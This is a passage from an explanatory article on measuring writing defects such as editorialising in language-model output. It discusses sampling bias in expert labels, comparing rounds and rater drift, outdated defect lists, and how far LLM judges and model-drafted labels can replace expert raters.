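| Share of its editorialising texts that lose | 60% | 90% |
| Rate among its losing texts | 20% | 13% |

The last row is the true rate multiplied by the share of editorialising texts that lose, then divided by the share of all texts that lose. The stronger model rarely loses without an obvious fault, so faults are concentrated in its few losing texts.

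Labelling only the disputed texts can have the opposite effect. If both raters usually reject texts that obviously editorialise, they seldom disagree about them, so few such texts reach the expert who labels defects. For example, if 10% of all texts editorialise, and raters disagree about 10% of those but 30% of clean texts, the expert will find editorialising in less than 4% of the disputed texts.

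The developer can still use a selected sample if every text had a known chance of selection. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, experts label all the losing texts and a random fifth of the winning ones. They find editorialising in 300 of the 1,000 losing texts and 10 of the 200 labelled winning texts. The raw rate is 310 out of 1,200, or 26%. Each labelled winner stands for five, so the right estimate for all the texts counts it five times, which gives 350 out of 2,000, or 17.5%. Nobody can make this correction if the raters chose which texts to label, or if the developer didn't record how the selection worked.

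### Comparing one round with the next

The existing labels describe texts from an earlier version of the model, so they can only be the baseline for a new version. Experts have to label texts that the new version generates.

The requests used for the comparison must stay out of training, along with their texts and labels, so the developer should set them aside before the first training run. Otherwise the new version may learn to handle those requests well without improving on others. For their detector, Duan and Li used 40 papers for training and 10 others for testing, with a different model writing the test reviews. They left out the 630 labelled reviews that didn't fit this split.

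Both rounds also need the same guidelines, including the same rule for counting a text as defective. Shaib and colleagues report bias in 32.7% of the texts that all three copy-editors labelled, although each copy-editor seems to have marked it in about 14%. The larger figure is consistent with counting a text if any of the three marked it. A developer who used this rule in one round and the average of the copy-editors' individual rates in the other could more than double a defect's rate, or halve it, without changing the model. If the guidelines have to change, experts should relabel a sample of the old texts under the new ones.

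Raters apply the same guidelines differently. The harshest of Freitag and colleagues' six German raters gave an average of 2.45 penalty points per segment, and the most lenient gave 1.69. If the harshest had rated an old system and the most lenient an equally good replacement, the replacement would have received 31% fewer penalty points. Scores varied more within individual error categories. One rater of Chinese-to-English translations gave over three times as many points for fluency errors as another. Some of the variation comes from differences between documents, since each rater read only half of them.

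Some raters from the first round should therefore work on the second, and the form should store each rater's code with every label so that the developer can compare the two versions rater by rater. Returning raters' standards may also drift, as happened with the experts who rescored business proposals after three months, so it helps to mix some old texts in with the new ones without telling anybody which is which. If the first round found editorialising in 14% of the old texts and the second finds it in only 10% of them, the developer should compare the new version's rate with 10%, not 14%. With 200 old texts, the margin of error is about 4 points, so this check can reveal a large shift in standards but not a small one.

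### Categories go out of date

A defect list describes the models that existed when it was written. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, the volunteers behind Wikipedia's advice page, *Signs of AI writing*, have tracked machine-written text since late 2023. Successive versions of the page therefore give a rough record of how models' habits have changed. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the October 2025 version, and a copy from that December also survives.

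| Habit | Earlier | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ending sections with a summary | A current sign in December 2025 | A historical sign, typical of older models |
| Overusing "delve" | Common in 2023 and early 2024 | Much rarer since 2025 |
| Punctuation | Em dashes listed as a sign in October 2025 | More full stops and commas, and shorter sentences, from mid-2026 |
| Editorialising | Reminders that something is "important to note" | Remarks on why a distinction or nuance matters |

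By October 2026, Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing listed a different set of habits as the most common in new machine-written text, including Markdown (formatting with symbols such as asterisks), hedging about which sources were available, vague claims of connection and stock remarks about media coverage. As an example of vague connection, the editors contrast "was the CEO" with being "associated with leadership" of the company. In the footbridge article, "The council paid for the bridge" might become "The council has been associated with the funding of the bridge". A rater who could label only opinions and claims credited to unnamed people would have nowhere to record this defect. A new model could then show lower rates of both labelled defects while its articles became harder to understand.

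The page gives no rates, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits are, and its contents depend partly on which chatbots people use to edit Wikipedia. Still, the pace of change suggests that a list reused for several years could become outdated.

A label defined by a description of the defect stays useful longer than one defined by a list of phrases. "The writer's own opinion in a text that should be neutral" covers both "it's important to note" and whatever phrase replaces it, provided the team updates the examples in the guidelines. Raters also need an "other" category with room for a short explanation. If the same complaint keeps appearing there, the team can make it a category and have experts check a random sample of old texts for it, so that the new category has a baseline too.

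A team can eventually drop a category that no longer turns up. If raters find no examples in 400 random texts, the true rate is probably below 0.75% (3 divided by 400). If they catch only 60% of examples, the limit rises to 1.25%. That rate, one text in 80, is low enough to stop looking for a stock phrase but may still be too high for false dates or invented sources.

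## How much of the labelling can models take over?

Comparing how often two models editorialise can cost $36,000 in expert time if the experts miss some instances. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to do a rater's job, can label the same texts for less than a cent each. The developer then has to decide which parts of the work still need an expert.

### Models draft, experts correct

An expert who starts from a model's error marks only has to delete the wrong ones and add the missing ones, which might be much faster than starting from scratch. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) with professional translators who regularly use MQM. The translators reviewed news translations that already had marks from their own earlier review, from a colleague or from one of two automatic systems. They didn't know the source of the marks and could change anything. The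 ranges below cover Chinese to English and English to German.

| What translators did | Their own marks | A colleague's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Added, per 100 existing marks | 30–41 | 55–59 | 174–202 |

The automatic drafts missed most of the errors. Translators working without a draft had marked 2.7 times as many, and judging by the figures in the table, only about 30% of the final marks came from the draft. Correcting a draft therefore saved only 12% of the time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. That would save between 30 cents and $1.80 on a pair of texts that costs $15 to label.

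The second pass improved the labels. When two translators had each marked the same translations once, their scores ranked a pair of translations the same way, ties included, about 53% of the time for Chinese and 57% for German. After a second human pass on both sets of marks, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%. No translator worked on both of the sets being compared, so copying can't explain the increase. Most of it probably came from catching errors missed the first time, since even translators reviewing their own work added at least 30 marks for every 100 they had made. Starting from an automatic draft also brought labels closer to these twice-checked ones in nearly every comparison, without a second human reading.

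The drafts came from systems built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which developers have long since replaced. A better draft might save much more time, but it would also give raters more reason to stop looking for errors themselves. To test whether raters accepted whatever they were given, Riley and colleagues falsely marked random words as major errors in one document per language. On average, raters left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. Most raters kept a smaller share, but one kept 79%. A team that uses drafts can plant a few false marks and have anyone who accepts them work from unmarked text instead.

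### Experts take the disputed items

A developer could instead let models label the easy items and send only the hard ones to experts. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) treats this routing as something a system can learn. Any such system needs a way to tell which items are hard before an expert has looked at them.

Disagreement among models is one such sign. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured it with this formula:

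D = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all labels chosen) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. If six models split three to three between editorialising and promotional wording, D is 0.39. If four choose editorialising and the other two choose two other labels, one each, D is 0.48, because D also depends on how many different labels are chosen.

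He et al. worked with two education experts sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. The experts wrote a first codebook (a set of category definitions and examples) in January 2026 and revised it for six months while labelling transcripts. Separately, six models from different companies applied the first codebook to 6,595 other remarks. The researchers took cases where the models disagreed and tried three ways of getting help from the experts, after which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a new codebook. The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 remarks whose categories the experts had already agreed on.

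| What the experts did | Time per expert | Models' accuracy with the resulting codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the first codebook | Not reported | 53.4% |
| Edited a model's proposed revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about the disputes | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised the codebook themselves | Six months, within a project of about 300 hours | 57.8% |

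Editing the model's revisions achieved almost nothing. The model had to predict which side of each boundary the experts would choose, and a revision could read well even when the prediction was wrong. Labelling a disputed case made the expert choose a side. The reasons probably helped because they were about particular cases. Lin and colleagues had found that experts' general criteria, written after the fact, usually made a model worse at matching their scores.

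Three hours of labelling can't replace six months of work, though, because the experts labelled the disputed cases after finishing their own codebook and drew on what they had learned. They had also written that codebook partly for themselves, while the model wrote for other models. The study covers one project with two experts, and about a third of the labels were wrong even with its best codebook.

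It gives better evidence that disagreement is a sign of difficulty. On 825 remarks that the experts had labelled earlier, the more three models disagreed, the less accurate their majority vote was. The best method also helped most with the ten categories on which models disagreed most. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, rose from 0.30 to 0.57, while F1 for the ten with the least disagreement rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

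Models can also agree and be wrong. Suppose several models agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs and are right on 95% of those. An expert who is right 90% of the time judges the other 300 at $6 each. The labels are then 93.5% right and cost about $1,800, compared with $6,000 if the expert judged every pair. But if the models share a bias toward assertive prose and are right on only 80% of the pairs they agree on, accuracy falls to 83%, and no expert sees the 140 wrong labels. Having the expert judge a random 100 of the agreed pairs costs another $600. If the expert and the models make separate mistakes, the expert would reject about 26 of the models' answers, compared with 14 if the models were 95% right. That difference is usually enough to reveal the problem.

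### A model learns from a small set of expert labels

Expert labels can also teach a model to sort a much larger collection. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of which had labels from models. Their panel's labels guided the sorting in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on pairs labelled by people.
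2. For each human-labelled pair, look for similar pairs in the collection. Take eight if the reward model chose the wrong text. If it chose the right one with probability P, take 8 × (1 − P), rounded up, which is three pairs at P = 0.7 and one at P = 0.95.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their answers.
4. Add the results and repeat.

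The human work stopped after eight rounds, with about a million pairs. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to filter the rest of the collection. A pair could stay if its original label matched this model's choice and the choice of either the language models or the best reward model so far.

In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unsorted pairs didn't improve the starting reward model, while adding sorted pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 sorted pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When the researchers reversed the labels on the rejected pairs and added them to the final training set, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many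 of the original labels were probably backwards.

Most of the benefit came from people's judgments. In a test of a single round, sorting by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human sorting added 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the models' prompts added 0.9 points over prompts without them. The researchers suggest that the models' limited ability may explain the 0.1-point result, so stronger models might need less human help.

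The same filter can spread a panel's mistakes. If Skywork's raters had favoured assertive prose, a reward model trained on their labels would have discarded many of the pairs in which the assertive text lost, or reversed their labels. Adding millions of pairs sorted by that model wouldn't reveal the bias. The human set was also small only in comparison with the 26 million sorted pairs, since the panel had worked on it for about nine months.

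A much smaller project also found that training on labels helped. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the copy-editors' full guide and asked it to highlight faulty passages. Less than a fifth of the text it highlighted matched the copy-editors' highlights, and it found less than a fifth of what they had highlighted, even with five worked examples in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned for the task reached about 30% on both measures, which is still far too low to use its labels unchecked.

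### Models without experts

The case for replacing human raters entirely with models is strongest when the raters are crowdworkers. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models mark errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts. One of the strongest models, o3-mini, cost $3.60 per 1,000 texts, compared with about $500 for crowdworkers, who were the best 50 of 230 people who took a qualifying test. All six models' marks overlapped with the crowdworkers' marks more than the crowdworkers' marks overlapped with each other. On a second measure, which corrects for chance agreement, only o3-mini did better than the crowdworkers. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 49.5% of the models' marks (including some from a second task, on propaganda) and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks were fully correct.

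That check doesn't cover errors that nobody marked, and there were probably many. Only about half of the text that the models correctly marked overlapped with anything the crowdworkers had marked. Models and people were finding different errors, which is a reason to combine their marks. The models compared less well with experts. On labelling 18 categories of propaganda technique, every model agreed with the expert raters less than the experts agreed with each other.

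The number of errors marked also depends heavily on which model does the marking. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) compared models with crowdworkers on 496 short hotel descriptions. Two sets of crowdworkers marked 320 and 315 errors, GPT-4o marked 556 and Gemma 3 marked 178, while o3-mini marked very few, though accurately. If a developer switched from GPT-4o to Gemma 3 between two rounds of evaluation, the error count could fall by two-thirds even if the text hadn't improved. The crowdworkers' counts weren't reliable either, as only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When company experts reviewed a sample of the crowd's marks, they found no real error in slightly over half.

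How well a model can do expert labelling seems to depend on the specific task, even within one field. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models on 200 items from each of five datasets labelled by experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Among four models without extended reasoning, the best result was 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47.5% on another. Models that reasoned at length before answering did significantly better in only one of the study's comparisons, and only on two of the five datasets. Groups of three models that discussed their answers became more accurate and almost completely agreed by the end. But one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer whether it was right or wrong, so the agreement is poor evidence that the labels were correct.

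Defects in prose were harder still. Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini which texts were slop, and the models labelled between 3% and 8% of them as slop, compared with about 35% for the copy-editors. This is a weak test because the copy-editors hardly agreed with each other on that question. The researchers then asked GPT-5 about one defect category at a time. GPT-5 marked something in 80% of the news articles and the copy-editors did in 82%, and the researchers concluded that the model and the copy-editors largely agreed on which articles had faults. However, if a program flagged 80% of the articles at random, about 82% of those it flagged would be ones the copy-editors had marked, and it would find 80% of all the articles they had marked. GPT-5's figures were 81% and 83%, so the overlap may be due to chance. GPT-5 also marked 374 passages, while the copy-editors marked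 135, mostly in different places.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these four studies, so current models may not fail in the same ways. The failures are still a guide to what to check before relying on a model: how many marks it makes, whether they are in the right places, and whether its accuracy holds for each kind of text.

### A judge that matches the crowd

An LLM judge can pass such a check and still be unsuitable if the labels used to check it came from the wrong people. Jha had three open models from 2026, two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each. On comparisons where a judge gave the same answer whichever text came first, it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. In Jha's planned main analysis, which covered all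 the comparisons, the gaps were only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. The judges' lean towards the crowdworkers is therefore probably real but small. Jha suggests that it could come from training on crowdworkers' preferences, but had no information about the models' training data to test this.

A judge model's small lean toward one group of raters matters because a single agreement figure can hide it. Suppose a judge matches crowdworkers on 85% of pairs, and crowdworkers and experts choose different winners on 20%. If the judge disagrees with crowdworkers only on pairs where experts do too, it matches the experts on 95% of pairs. If it disagrees with crowdworkers only where experts agree with them, it matches the experts on 65%. The developer can't tell which case applies from the 85% figure alone. The pairs on which the two groups differ are the ones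 that justify paying for an expert, such as a pair where one response is a confident paragraph with a false date.

The order of the two texts and the reply format affected Jha's judges more than the lean did. When the two texts swapped places, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the reply format, one judge gave the same answer only 47% of the time. Developers should therefore show judges every pair in both orders, and repeat any check against human labels after changing the prompt.

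### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

Experts don't have to relabel everything to correct a biased judge. Suppose an LLM judge checks 10,000 texts for editorialising and flags 2,000. Experts then label a random 200 of the flagged texts and a random 200 of the others, without knowing which are which. They find editorialising in 100 of the flagged texts and 5 of the others. The corrected rate is

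(share flagged × share of those with the defect) + (share not flagged × share of those with the defect)

or 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.12. The judge's own figure of 20% was far too high. The margin of error on the 12% is about 2.2 points, and without the judge the experts would have to label about 800 random texts to do as well. At $7.50 a text, half the price of a pair, that is $3,000 instead of $6,000. The saving shrinks if the judge's flags are less accurate, and a judge that flagged texts at random would save nothing.

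The same method works for preferences. If the judge prefers Alder's text to Birch's in 60% of pairs, and experts prefer Alder's in 75% of a sample of those pairs and 20% of a sample of the rest, Alder's corrected preference rate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 53%. This removes the judge's bias towards crowd preferences, because the experts' sample determines the final rate.

Each model needs its own expert sample, as when correcting for human raters' mistakes, and each new version of the model or the judge needs a new one.

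Correcting the total doesn't change the individual labels, so half of the 2,000 flags are still wrong. That is a problem if the developer wants to train a reward model on them. Experts could check every flag in 67 hours, at two minutes each, for $4,000, while labelling all 10,000 texts would cost $75,000. The developer would get about 1,000 real examples of editorialising and miss about 200 that the judge never flagged. But if experts accept false flags as often as Riley and colleagues' translators kept planted errors, 130 to 250 of the 1,000 false flags would also end up in the training data.
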